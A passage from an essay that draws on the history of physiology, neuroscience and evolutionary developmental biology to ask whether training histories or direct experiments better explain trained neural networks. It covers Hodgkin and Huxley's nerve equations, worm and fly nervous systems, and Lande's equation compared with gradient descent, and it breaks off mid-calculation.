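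Critics answered that the liver might only store sugar from earlier meals. In 1855 Bernard removed the liver of a meat-fed dog and ran water through its vessels for about forty minutes, until neither the water nor the tissue contained any sugar. A day later the liver contained plenty of sugar again, though it had received no blood or food. Two years later he isolated the starch-like substance from which the liver makes sugar and named it glycogen. The critics were partly right that the liver has a store, but it stores glycogen, which the animal can make without eating sugar.

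None of these experiments required knowledge of how livers evolved or how they grow, and most of them came before *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Bernard did look for sugar in the livers of many kinds of animals, which showed that dogs were not a special case. He later found that glycogen collects in the placenta before the foetal liver can store it, which no one would have expected from an account of the adult liver.

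### Hodgkin and Huxley's equation for the nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is a brief change in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre, or axon. By the 1940s physiologists suspected that it depends on sodium and potassium, which carry electric charge as they cross the axon's membrane. To test this they needed an axon wide enough to hold a wire. A typical mammalian axon is less than 20 micrometres across, but The Physiological Society's *Jet propulsion* describes one in the squid that measures about half a millimetre. This axon triggers the muscles that squirt out water when the squid flees, and its width speeds the signal by lowering the axon's internal electrical resistance.

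Physiologists learned of the squid giant axon through comparative anatomy. Keynes's *J.Z. and the Discovery of Squid Giant Nerve Fibres* recounts that J. Z. Young was studying the nerves of octopuses in 1932, then turned to squid, and in 1936 travelled to Woods Hole in Massachusetts to prove that some odd structures in their mantles were giant nerve fibres. Physiologists who later used the axon needed to know that it was big, but not how it had become big.

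An impulse is hard to study because the voltage across the membrane alters how easily ions cross it, and the ions that cross alter the voltage in turn. The voltage clamp breaks this loop with a feedback circuit that moves the voltage suddenly to a chosen value and then supplies whatever current is needed to hold it there. The experimenter can then measure how much current the membrane passes at that voltage. George Marmont began to build a voltage clamp in Kenneth Cole's laboratory just after the Second World War. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, Alan Hodgkin noticed on a visit in 1948 that the current in their recordings always started late, which did not fit Andrew Huxley's earlier simulations of the impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley guessed that the electronics were too slow.

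With a clamp of their own, they measured the current in ordinary sea water and again in sea water with its sodium replaced by choline, which let them separate the sodium current from the potassium current. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, then wrote the total current through a patch of membrane as

I = C·dV/dt + g_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + g_Na·m³·h·(V − V_Na) + g_L·(V − V_L).

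Here V is the membrane's departure from its resting voltage. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The other three are the currents carried by potassium, sodium, and a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance (how easily those ions cross) multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which their current would stop. The numbers n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available. A jump in voltage makes m rise quickly, which lets sodium in. Then h falls and shuts off the sodium current, while n rises slowly and lets potassium out.

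Each of the three follows a rule of the same form. For potassium it is

dn/dt = α·(1 − n) − β·n,

where α and β depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley raised n to the fourth power because potassium conductance rises with a delay when the voltage jumps but falls without one when it returns, and a fourth power has both properties. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think it worth the trouble.

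They found α and β by fitting the clamp records. Under the clamp the voltage is constant, so n approaches a final value along an exponential curve. For a jump of 26 millivolts, for example, the steps were:

1. The potassium conductance settled at 6.84 units, against an estimated maximum of 24.31. The fourth root of the ratio gives a final n of 0.728.
2. The time constant that best fitted the rising curve was 3.8 milliseconds.
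3. Then α = 0.728 / 3.8 = 0.192 per millisecond, and β = (1 − 0.728) / 3.8 = 0.072 per millisecond.

They repeated this for jumps from 6 to 109 millivolts, pooled the results from several axons, and drew simple curves through the points to get α and β at any voltage. They treated m and h similarly.

Hodgkin and Huxley had not yet dealt with a travelling impulse, so they tested their equation by calculating one. They could solve it step by step for an impulse moving at a steady speed, but they had to guess the speed first. They adjusted the guess until the calculated voltage returned to rest instead of heading towards plus or minus infinity. Using the radius, internal resistance and capacitance of one axon, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the 21.2 measured in that axon. The equation also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse, a threshold below which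 none starts, and a period afterwards when the fibre will not fire again. They had not adjusted any constants to fit these results.

Physiologists fitted models of a system's parts under artificial conditions, then predicted how the whole system would behave under other conditions. This is a demanding standard for explaining a finished system. An interpretability researcher could do something similar by describing a circuit using one set of inputs, then predicting the network's errors on another set.

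Hodgkin and Huxley regarded their equation as an empirical description, and thought that equations of a very different form could probably have fitted the data equally well. They had begun with a theory that charged molecules carry sodium across the membrane. They gave it up because it implied a large outward current before the inward one, and their records showed no sign of this. They then suggested that charged particles might shift within the membrane and let ions through, but warned that the equation's success was no evidence for this mechanism. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels. Hodgkin had predicted, according to Keynes, that moving charges in the membrane would produce tiny currents, and two groups first recorded these in 1974.

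The equation also predicts too much exchange of potassium and omits the slower processes that keep a nerve supplied with the right ions in a living animal. *Spark or Sound*, a 2026 article, discusses a continuing disagreement between physicists and biologists about whether the impulse is basically electrical or something like a sound wave in the membrane. The dispute is about what physically happens in a nerve now, so neither side needs to know the squid's ancestry.

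Evolutionary history is more relevant to whether findings from squid nerves apply to human nerves, because shared descent is a good reason to expect similar machinery in both. Hodgkin and Huxley relied instead on experiments in which changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects on many tissues. They expected other tissues to share the mechanism but to have very different values for some of the constants. An evolutionary biologist could have told them where to look for similarities, but they would still have had to measure the constants.

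### Why physiology stood apart

Physiologists left evolution out deliberately. Haig (2023), in *Femmes finales*, traces their attitude to a change that began in Germany before Darwin published. In 1842 Emil du Bois-Reymond reported that he and Ernst Brücke had sworn an oath that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in organisms. With Hermann Helmholtz and Carl Ludwig, they rebuilt physiology on that basis and excluded "final causes", which explain a thing by its purpose. By the time biologists were arguing over natural selection, continental physiologists already had a method that did not rely on it.

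The British physiologist John Burdon Sanderson wrote in 1893 that the physiologist's question "is ever How, rather than Why". He qualified this three years later, saying that physiologists accepted that organisms are adapted and constantly used this fact to guide discovery, but did not offer it as an explanation. Harvey had done much the same. He suspected a large flow of blood partly because the vessels are large and nature does "nothing in vain". For Harvey this was a belief about nature's wisdom, and Darwin later supplied a better reason for a weaker version of it. So physiologists made assumptions about purpose even when they left history out. Haig describes later physiologists as keeping such thoughts as a guilty secret.

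Haig's example of a scientist who did not hide them is Darwin. Orchids have elaborate devices that carry pollen from one flower to another, and Darwin inferred that self-fertilisation must do some harm that makes these devices worth having. He then bred plants to test this, and in 1876 published direct evidence of the harm. Thinking about selection led him to an experiment that a strict follower of Burdon Sanderson might have done, but would have had less reason to try.

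Horseman (2026), in *Biological Theories in the Domain of Physiology*, makes the stronger claim that physiology has general theories of its own. Evolutionary theory explains how inherited traits change over generations, but not how an individual organism stays alive. The main theory that explains this is homeostasis, which holds that organisms keep their internal conditions fairly stable while their surroundings change. Bernard proposed the idea in the 1870s and Walter Cannon named it in the 1920s. Cannon listed limits for many substances in the blood. For instance, a person with less than 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre has too little blood sugar, and above 180 some of the glucose spills into the urine. Bernard's finding that the liver makes sugar fits this theory, because the liver can supply the blood with sugar between meals.

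Homeostasis does not cover growth, reproduction or the change from caterpillar to butterfly, because these processes do not serve to keep the body stable. Horseman proposes a second theory for them and coins the name "kinorhesis" for it. The theory brings development back into physiology as a process that happens in a living body, but does not treat it as the history of the adult body.

Horseman and Burdon Sanderson disagree about what makes physiology independent. Burdon Sanderson explained everything by physical law, while Horseman holds that no amount of physics or chemistry would yield a theory like homeostasis. Horseman seems to have the better account of how physiologists choose their questions, since the squid axon obeys the laws of electricity whether or not it carries a signal. But Horseman also defends homeostasis in the broadest possible sense, to allow for normal variation and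 responses to stress, which makes it harder to say what finding would count against it. The Hodgkin-Huxley equation is much narrower, and one wrong prediction of the signal's speed could have refuted it.

Physiologists who know about homeostasis can start studying an unfamiliar gland with some expectation of what it does. Researchers who examine the inside of a neural network have fewer such expectations, and those they have come largely from general knowledge of training.

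### Many settings for one rhythm

The heart and the giant axon are favourable cases because each does one main thing and researchers could see or measure the parts that mattered. Small circuits of neurons have proved harder to explain, even when researchers know every cell.

In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons drives the stomach muscles in a steady three-part rhythm. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of these neurons to produce that rhythm. They built a three-cell model using equations descended from Hodgkin and Huxley's. They took several versions of each cell, varied the strengths of seven connections, and simulated every combination, more than 20 million in all. About 450,000 (2%) produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters.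 Some of these circuits behaved almost identically even though their cells and connections differed greatly.

So nobody can infer the settings from the rhythm. Averaging across animals is also risky, because the average of two settings that work may not work. Hodgkin and Huxley had pooled data from their axons without this problem, but Marder and other colleagues showed in 2002 that a model neuron built from average conductances can behave differently from the neurons whose conductances were averaged.

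Two lobsters with the same rhythm may have arrived at it by different routes, and history could explain why one lobster has its particular settings. But to learn what those settings are, a physiologist would do better to measure them in the animal. Researchers can already read every weight in a neural network. They still need to find out whether an explanation of one network will apply to another that does the same task, which is the complaint Biderman and colleagues make about studies of single models. The answer may depend on the level of detail. All 20 million model circuits had the same three kinds of cell and the same possible connections, so an account of which cell sets the pace and which cells hold back the others might cover many of them, even where an account of exact strengths would cover only one.

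### The worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, arranged in nearly the same way in every adult hermaphrodite. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a map of its nervous system, traced by hand through electron microscope pictures of thin slices. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and about 600 direct electrical connections.

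The map has been very useful. In work published in 1985, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to guide laser ablation of single cells. They identified the neurons that sense a light touch and those that pass the signal on to make the worm back away or move forward. Yet in 2026, forty years after the map appeared, researchers can still explain only part of what the worm does.

One reason is that a wiring diagram omits much of what a neuron does. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and not always whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. It also omits chemical signals that drift between neurons with no synapse joining them. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Francesco Randi, Anuj Sharma, Sophie Dvali and Andrew Leifer used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, for more than 23,000 pairs. The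 responses differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy. In mutant worms with defects in one kind of chemical release, some of the signals disappeared, including fast ones between neurons with no direct connection. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the anatomy did.

Simulations have the problem that Prinz and colleagues described. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a model of 136 of the worm's neurons attached to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food. Nobody has measured all the connection strengths, so the researchers adjusted those in the model until its activity resembled recordings from real worms. The match shows that the chosen strengths could produce the activity, but other strengths might produce it too.

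Worm biologists mainly lack measurements of the living nervous system, not a record of its development. John Sulston and colleagues had traced every cell division from egg to hatching by 1983, and in 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues published wiring maps of eight worm brains at different ages from birth to adulthood. Few animals have a fuller developmental record. It shows which connections grow and which stay stable, but not the connections' strengths or the drifting chemical signals, which Randi and colleagues had to study by intervening on living worms. A neural network has neither gap, because its file contains the sign and strength of every connection and its program specifies every other way one unit can affect another. Researchers who cannot explain a trained network therefore cannot blame missing measurements, as worm biologists often can.

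## What development and evolution added

Although a full developmental record has not been enough to explain the worm's nervous system, the study of development and evolution has answered other questions that physiologists could not answer or had no reason to ask. Biologists have used it to explain why some organs have a shape that no present use requires, and to show that very different animals build their organs with related genes. Embryologists have also given physiologists a way to sort neurons into groups that they can switch on or off. This contribution matters most for the argument about networks because it helps explain how a finished system works.

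### The detour of the laryngeal nerve

The larynx, or voice box, sits at the top of the windpipe. Most of its muscles receive their signals through the recurrent laryngeal nerve, a branch of the vagus nerve, which leaves the brain through the base of the skull. The larynx is not far below the skull, but the nerve runs down into the chest, loops under a large artery and climbs back up the neck. In humans the returning part is about 12 centimetres long on the left and 5 or 6 on the right, according to *Neurological Complications in Thyroid Surgery*. Wedel (2012) calculates in *A monument of inefficiency* that the whole route from brain to larynx is nearly 5 metres long in the tallest giraffes, whose necks reach up to 2.4 metres.

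A physiologist can trace the nerve, time its signals and cut it to see which muscles stop working. None of this explains the detour, but the embryo does:

1. An early embryo has no neck. Its head and heart lie close together, with a series of tissue arches between them, each with its own artery. The laryngeal nerve supplies the sixth arch and passes behind that arch's artery.
2. As the neck grows, the heart and its arteries move down into the chest. They drag the nerve with them, and its fibres lengthen to stay attached to the brain at one end and the larynx at the other.
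3. On the left, part of the sixth artery survives next to the aorta and holds the nerve in the chest. On the right, that part disappears, so the nerve slips up to the fourth artery, which becomes the start of the artery to the right arm.

If this account is right, a person whose fourth artery disappeared on the right should have nothing there to hold the nerve down. Fewer than 1% of humans come close to being a natural experiment for this. They lack that artery, the artery to their right arm branches off the aorta in an unusual place, and their right nerve usually runs straight to the larynx. *Increased prediction of right nonrecurrent laryngeal nerve in thyroid surgery* reports 9 direct nerves in 1,574 cases. Occasionally the right nerve loops around the misplaced artery instead, according to *Intraoperative Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve Monitoring During Pediatric Cardiac and Thoracic Surgery*.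 A direct nerve on the left is much rarer and occurs in people whose internal organs are reversed left to right.

A surgeon who sees the misplaced artery on a scan can expect the nerve to take a direct route and avoid cutting the nerve. This prediction requires knowledge of how development works and a scan of the adult patient, but no record of that patient's own development.

Wedel extends the explanation to extinct animals. All living four-limbed vertebrates have the looping nerve, so their common ancestor and the dinosaurs probably had it too. The neck of *Supersaurus* was at least 14 metres long, which implies nerve fibres of more than 28 metres. The slowest pain fibres in living animals carry signals at about half a metre per second, so the signal for a dull ache in the larynx might have taken almost a minute to reach the brain.

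According to Wedel, evolution has never removed the detour because it is too deeply embedded in how embryos grow. No known species has lost it, even among giraffes and ostriches, and people with a direct nerve on one side still have a looping one on the other. Wedel's explanation is a reasonable inference, but nobody can test it by rerunning vertebrate evolution to see whether a direct nerve ever appears. Biologists have done this kind of experiment on a small scale with *E. coli*.

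The detour also creates problems that physiologists can study without knowing its origin. To swallow, an animal has to coordinate its larynx with throat muscles whose nerve takes a much shorter route. In giraffes, the fibres of the long nerve are thicker and better insulated, which speeds up their signals and partly offsets the extra distance.

### Spandrels and invented stories

The nerve also sends branches to the gullet and windpipe, but it didn't need to detour through the chest to reach them. *The pararecurrent nerve in dogs, and sometimes people too*, a blog post about the nerve's anatomy, explains that in the embryo, parts of the gullet and windpipe pass through the same arches as the larynx, so the same nerve supplies them. It could have done so without the loop. Someone who knew only the adult anatomy might think these branches were the reason for the detour.

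Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned more generally against such guesses in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four round arches, and Gould and Lewontin called the tapering triangular surfaces between neighbouring arches spandrels. They argued that putting a dome on round arches always produces spandrels, and that the artists who covered these with mosaics just made good use of them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin accused many evolutionary biologists of dividing animals into separate traits and inventing a use for each one. When one story failed, these biologists tried another and seldom asked whether the trait might be a by-product. Gould and Lewontin did not deny that selection produces adaptations.

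One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. While the males were away, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and their mates. Later they attacked much less. Barash concluded that males guard against raising another male's young and relax once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply learned that the model was a dummy. The obvious test was to show males the model for the first time after laying. Gould and Lewontin added that another team had since repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that the males never attacked their mates.

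The evidence against Barash's story came from an experiment on living birds, and the control that Gould and Lewontin proposed would also have been an experiment on living birds. Neither required a record of how bluebirds evolved. Saphra makes a complaint much like Gould and Lewontin's about pleasing stories about finished networks, and she recommends using training checkpoints as a remedy. For some stories, a better control on the finished network might work just as well.

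Showing that something is a by-product also takes evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1995 that the builders of St Mark's could have filled the corners below the dome in other ways, and may have chosen spandrels because they offered a good surface for mosaics. For the laryngeal nerve, biologists know the process that produces the loop and have seen what happens when part of that process fails. They rarely have such good evidence, and without it a developmental explanation may be as much of an invention as an adaptive one.

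### Related genes for very different eyes

Comparing adult organs can also hide what animals have in common. The best-known examples are the Hox genes, which help determine what each part of the body becomes from head to tail. Very different animals share these genes. *The Prodigal Genetics Returns* (Novick, 2018), a dissertation in the philosophy of biology, describes this discovery as a crucial early finding of evo-devo.

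Experimenters made flies activate the Hox gene *Antennapedia* throughout their bodies, and the flies grew legs where their antennae should have been. When experimenters did this with a mouse Hox gene, *HoxB6*, the flies again grew fly legs in place of antennae.

The gene *eyeless* allowed a similar test for a whole organ. Biologists had known since 1915 that flies with a defective copy have small eyes or none. Mice and humans have a closely related gene, *Pax6*, and defects in it damage their eyes too. But such defects show only that the animal needs the gene to make an eye, as it needs many others. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, asked whether activating *eyeless* in the wrong place would be enough to start one. Their method had three steps:

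1. They took flies that make a yeast protein, GAL4, only in certain tissues of the larva, such as those that will become wings, legs and antennae.
2. They crossed these with flies carrying an extra copy of *eyeless* attached to a stretch of DNA that GAL4 activates.
3. Offspring that inherited both parts activated *eyeless* wherever they made GAL4.

Halder and colleagues tried about 20 strains of GAL4 flies, but only 3 gave offspring that survived to adulthood. With the strain they studied most closely, every fly that inherited both parts and grew up at 25°C had extra eye tissue. It appeared on the wings, the antennae, all six legs and the small balancing organs behind the wings. One wing carried about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye. The facets had lenses, pigment cells and a full set of light-sensing cells. Early evidence suggested these cells responded to light, but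 the researchers did not know whether they were properly connected to the brain.

When Halder and colleagues used the mouse gene instead, extra eyes grew again, with the facets of a fly's eye rather than the single lens of a mouse's. So the mouse gene could start the process, but the fly's other genes determined what kind of eye resulted. Halder and colleagues estimated that there are more than 2,500 of these other genes. A marker gene inserted at random into the DNA was active in the developing eye in about 15% of a large sample of fly strains, and they applied that percentage to an assumed total of at least 17,000 genes.

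Researchers called *eyeless* the master control gene for eyes and proposed that it plays this role throughout the animal kingdom. Later experiments support a weaker claim. *Pax6 in Collembola* reports that *Pax6* genes from two springtails, small relatives of insects, both produced extra eyes in flies, but one gene made distinctly smaller eyes than the other and none on the antennae. *Cloning and Functional Analysis of Pax6 from the Hydrothermal Vent Tubeworm Ridgeia* reports that the mouse gene restored normal eyes to flies with a defective *eyeless*, while flies given the tubeworm's gene died as pupae without heads.

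A physiologist would have had no reason to expect this connection, just as with the related heart genes of flies and humans, and does not need it to explain how either eye forms an image. It is more useful for explaining why a child was born with defective eyes. The inheritance is more than 500 million years old, but biologists discovered it by comparing the genes of living animals and altering the development of living flies.

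### Sorting the neurons of the spinal cord

The strongest case for studying development comes from research on how animals control movement, where development has helped explain how the adult works. Hodgkin and Huxley could study a single axon wide enough to hold a wire, but in the spinal cord many kinds of small neurons lie mixed together. To walk, an animal has to alternate between the muscles that bend each joint and those that straighten it, and inhibitory neurons in the cord help stop both from pulling at once.

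Physiologists had already defined several types of inhibitory neuron by what excites them and what they inhibit. A Renshaw cell, for example, receives signals from motor neurons, which drive the muscles, and inhibits motor neurons in return. A Ia inhibitory neuron responds to stretch in one muscle and inhibits the motor neurons of the opposing muscle. Physiologists discovered these causal roles without embryology. But a researcher with an electrode can record from only a few cells at a time and cannot silence every cell of one type to see how walking changes.

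Embryologists supplied a way to do this. As *Organization of the Mammalian Locomotor CPG* explains, substances spread from the top and bottom edges of the embryo's neural tube, which later becomes the spinal cord. Their concentration varies with height, so dividing cells at different heights activate different genes. Depending on their height, these cells produce motor neurons or one of four classes of connecting neuron, V0 to V3. Biologists can remove one of these classes by using a gene that is active only in that class. Mice without V0 neurons move their left and right legs together instead of alternately, according to *Preclinical evidence supporting the clinical development of central pattern generator-modulating therapies*.

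Britz, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A genetically defined asymmetry underlies the inhibitory control of flexor–extensor locomotor movements*, compared two classes of inhibitory neurons, V1 and V2b. V1 neurons activate the gene *En1* and V2b neurons activate *Gata3*, but some brain cells also use these genes, and mice die around birth if all the cells that use either gene are killed or silenced. Britz and colleagues therefore bred mice in which a neuron became sensitive to diphtheria toxin only if it had used the chosen gene and lay towards the rear of the body. An injection of toxin then killed more than 90% of the V1 neurons in the middle and lower spinal cord and spared the motor neurons next to them.

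Britz and colleagues used a drug to make week-old mouse pups step in the air. Pups without V1 neurons kept their hind legs bent, opening the ankle to less than 80 degrees, compared with about 145 in normal pups. Pups without V2b neurons kept their hind legs straight and never closed the ankle below 130 degrees. The front legs stepped normally. These results fit the neurons' connections. V1 neurons supply more of the inhibition to motor neurons that bend the leg, while V2b neurons mostly contact those that straighten it. Losing V1 neurons therefore removes much of the inhibition on the bending muscles.

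This experiment depended on knowledge of development. *En1* is no longer active after birth, so researchers could not have used its activity to find V1 neurons in adult mice. While *En1* was active, each V1 neuron in these mice acquired a permanent change in its DNA that marked where the neuron came from.

Yet the embryonic classes do not match the physiologists' types. Renshaw cells are all V1 neurons, but Ia inhibitory neurons come from both V1 and V2b. The V1 class contains an estimated 50 subclasses, according to *V1 interneurons regulate the pattern and frequency of locomotor-like activity*. In *Hodological patterning as an organizing principle in vertebrate motor circuitry*, Glover (2025) argues that a neuron's embryonic band does not by itself predict its connections or function, which researchers have to work out case by case. He recommends sorting neurons by whether their axons cross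 the cord and whether the axons run up or down it. Each of the four resulting groups includes neurons from more than one band. But Glover also relies on evidence from embryos, since the groups occupy separate regions early in development and mix later.

Trevisan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptomic analysis of spinal V1 interneurons informs their multifunctional role in motor output*, separated two effects of V1 neurons. Killing all V1 neurons slows the rhythm of stepping and leaves the legs bent. When they deleted the *En1* gene from the spinal cord and left the neurons alive, the rhythm still slowed but the legs did not stay bent. They measured gene activity in 89,494 V1 cell nuclei from mice between birth and eight weeks old, and sorted the nuclei into 14 clusters. In newborn mice without *En1*, one small subset had almost vanished, falling from 6.3% of V1 neurons to 0.1%. The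 researchers suggest that this subset may help set the speed of stepping. Killing a different subset, which contains more than half of all V1 neurons, had not changed the speed.

All 14 clusters were present at every age, so adult neurons still have the differences that define the clusters. A biologist could in principle discover these subtypes from adult animals alone. However, V1 neurons are a small fraction of the cells in the cord, and Trevisan and colleagues collected them using a marker that depended on *En1*.

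### Activating fly neurons by lineage

In flies, biologists have tested this approach on most of the neurons that control the legs and wings. These neurons lie in the thoracic part of the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, and come from stem cells that biologists can recognise individually. Each time a stem cell divides, it produces a smaller cell, which divides once to make two neurons. The Notch signalling pathway is active in only one of the two. All the Notch-on neurons from one stem cell form one hemilineage, and all the Notch-off neurons form another. On each side of a segment, 25 stem cells make neurons for the adult, which gives 50 possible hemilineages. Cell death removes 17 of them, and the other 33 supply at least 90% of the adult neurons.

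In *Neuron hemilineages provide the functional ground plan for the Drosophila ventral nervous system*, Harris, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) studied what each hemilineage does. In the larva, a hemilineage's cells sit in a tight cluster, and in some fly strains a particular stretch of DNA is active in only one cluster. By adulthood, that activity has often faded and appeared in other cells. Harris and colleagues therefore fed many larvae a drug that allowed an enzyme to permanently cut the DNA of the chosen neurons, which marked them for life.

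They then gave the marked neurons a channel that opens when warm and makes them fire. They removed the flies' heads, to exclude commands from the brain, and warmed the bodies over about 50 seconds. A headless fly without the channel stands still and occasionally grooms itself. The others behaved very differently, depending on the hemilineage:

| Hemilineage | Usual response of the headless flies |
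|---|---|
| 9A | legs slowly splayed out |
| 19A | stood in place and waved the middle legs |
| 1A | walked forwards |
| 10B | moved erratically, mostly backwards |
| 2A | stood in place and beat the wings as if flying |
| 7B | raised the wings, jumped, then flapped, as in a normal takeoff |
| 12A | walked, then vibrated one wing, then buzzed both |

Harris and colleagues obtained results for 22 of the 33 hemilineages. Hemilineages with branches only in the part of the cord that serves the legs mostly changed the fly's posture, while those that reached the upper part tended to produce wing movements or coordinated actions. Harris and colleagues infer a hierarchy in which some hemilineages control simple movements and others combine these into behaviour. Other work also suggests that hemilineages are real units. *A question of lineage* (Sen, 2019) reports the finding that all the neurons in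 a hemilineage use the same neurotransmitter, the chemical they use to signal to other cells.

The experiment has limits that would also apply to an artificial network. Activating neurons shows what they can trigger, but not when the animal normally uses them or whether it could manage without them. The responses also varied, and only 54% of 25 flies beat their wings rapidly when 2A was active. In 12A, a few neurons help produce the male's courtship song, but activating the whole hemilineage by warming produced brief song-like movements that soon turned into general buzzing. The developmental group was too coarse a unit here, perhaps because its neurons had opposing effects.

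Some strains also marked the wrong neurons, so Harris and colleagues had to rule these out as the cause of the behavior. When they activated lineage 11, all 13 flies took off, but the strain sometimes marked axons from the brain too. When they blocked the mark in the thorax and left it in those axons, only 2 of 22 flies took off.

The list of hemilineages is process knowledge because it holds for every normal fly. But to find the neurons in a particular adult, Harris and colleagues usually needed a record they had made of that same fly as a larva. Once they had learned which bundles of fibres each hemilineage follows in the adult, they found a few strains that marked a hemilineage cleanly in adults, so they needed no larval record for those flies. The developmental record therefore mattered more for discovering the groups than for recognising them afterwards. It never replaced the physiology,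 since nobody knew that 7B could make a fly take off until someone activated it.

### Different routes to the same organ

Harris and colleagues expect most hemilineages to have kept their roles through much of insect evolution. Biologists can match individual stem cells between flies, grasshoppers and silverfish, and in some cases the matching cells produce similar neurons. But adult structures can stay the same while the process that builds them changes, which John True and Eric Haag called "developmental system drift" in 2001. Robinson (2011) explains in *Different Paths, Same Structure* that if a structure keeps its form, the animal deals with its surroundings as before, so selection does not act against changes in how the embryo makes it.

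The standard example is the vulva of roundworms, the opening through which they mate and lay eggs. In *C. elegans* and another species, *Pristionchus pacificus*, the same three cells form the vulva and respond to a signal from essentially the same source, but *C. elegans* relies mainly on the EGF pathway and *Pristionchus* on the Wnt pathway. Wang and Sommer (2011), in *Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk*, found that the Wnt pathway in *Pristionchus* also has new connections, and that some of its receptors, which are otherwise much like those of other animals, have gained new parts. The two species have evolved separately for about 250 million years, according to *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*.

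So a biologist who understood perfectly how the adult vulva works could not infer which signal had produced it. *What do rescue experiments with heterologous proteins tell us and what not?* points out that animals use the same few signalling pathways at many places and times, so knowing that cells received a Wnt signal does not reveal what they became either. The eye experiments show the same problem, since one mouse gene helps build a mouse's eye in a mouse and a fly's eye in a fly.

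Drift limits how far developmental knowledge from one species applies to another, though it does not make that knowledge useless. It can even affect whether lineage is a good way to sort cells. In *C. elegans*, the early cells of every embryo follow almost the same pattern, so a cell's ancestry reliably predicts its fate. *Plectus*, a study of a different group of roundworms, found that the descendants of one early cell end up in varying positions, and concluded that their fate depends on their position, not their ancestry. The adults still look like ordinary worms, but sorting those cells by ancestry would produce the wrong groups.

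## How gradient training differs from evolution and development

Harris and colleagues could group a fly's neurons by lineage because every neuron comes from a stem cell that biologists can recognise. An ordinary neural network has no lineages, because engineers fix the number of units before training starts and training changes only the weights. So developmental biology's most useful contribution to physiology, a way to sort cells by origin, has no direct counterpart in these networks. Whether other lessons carry over depends on which biological process training resembles. Evolution, development and learning within a lifetime are all plausible candidates.

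### Learning or evolution

Although both are called learning, training a network has to do more than learning does in an animal. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) mentions a system for answering questions about images that trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question a second, day and night, would need nearly four months to get that many answers. Many animals manage with far less experience. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

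Zador concludes that much animal behaviour is innate, and describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution shapes what an animal can do at birth, and in the inner loop the animal learns from its own experience. A network that starts from random weights has to get from training what an animal gets from both evolution and learning. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised learning", the usual name for training on labelled examples, could just as accurately (or inaccurately) be called "supervised evolution".

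In other ways training is closer to learning than to evolution. Evolution affects a brain only indirectly, through genes that influence how it grows, whereas learning and training both change the connections within a single brain or network.

| Process | What changes | What steers the change |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | the inherited traits of a population | differences in survival and reproduction, and chance |
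| Development | one body, from egg to adult | genes, signals between cells, surroundings |
| Learning | the connections in one brain | the animal's experience |
| Gradient training | the weights of one network | the slopes of the loss on training data |

### Lande's equation and the training rule

The closest mathematical likeness is with evolution. Biologists use an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s to predict how a population's average traits will change in one generation:

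Δz̄ = G·β.

Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, defines the terms for any number of traits:

- Δz̄ is a list of the changes in the population's mean traits.
- β, the selection gradient, lists the slope of relative fitness against each trait, with the other traits held constant. A positive slope means that individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.
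- G is a square table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries measure how much each trait varies genetically, and the other entries measure how far two traits vary together.

The training rule, with a common addition called weight decay, is

Δw = −η·g − η·λ·w.

Here w is the list of weights and Δw is its change in one step. The learning rate η is the step size, and g lists the slopes of the loss. The decay coefficient λ sets how strongly the last term pulls each weight towards zero. Without that term, the two equations have the same form, with the downhill direction −g corresponding to β and η to G.

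Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives an equation of Lande's form from a more general one by George Price:

1. In Price's equation, the change in a mean trait has two parts. One is the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by mean fitness. The other comes from differences between parents and their offspring.
2. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the second part is zero.
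3. If fitness follows nearly a straight line over the range of traits in the population, the covariance with fitness equals the slope of fitness times the variation in the traits.

Vanchurin interprets the result as gradient ascent on fitness, where the genotype corresponds to a network's weights and the phenotype to its neurons' activity.

The main difference is that gradient training calculates how to improve a single network, without needing a population of variants. Natural selection works on individuals that already differ, so a trait with no heritable variation stays the same however useful a change would be. In training, the program calculates a slope for every weight, which is how fast the error changes as that weight changes. This takes a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Estimating a billion slopes by trial would require testing about a billion slightly different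 networks.

G can also turn a population away from the direction that selection favours. Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and their selection gradients are 0.2 and −0.1. Then

- the first trait changes by 1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.12, and
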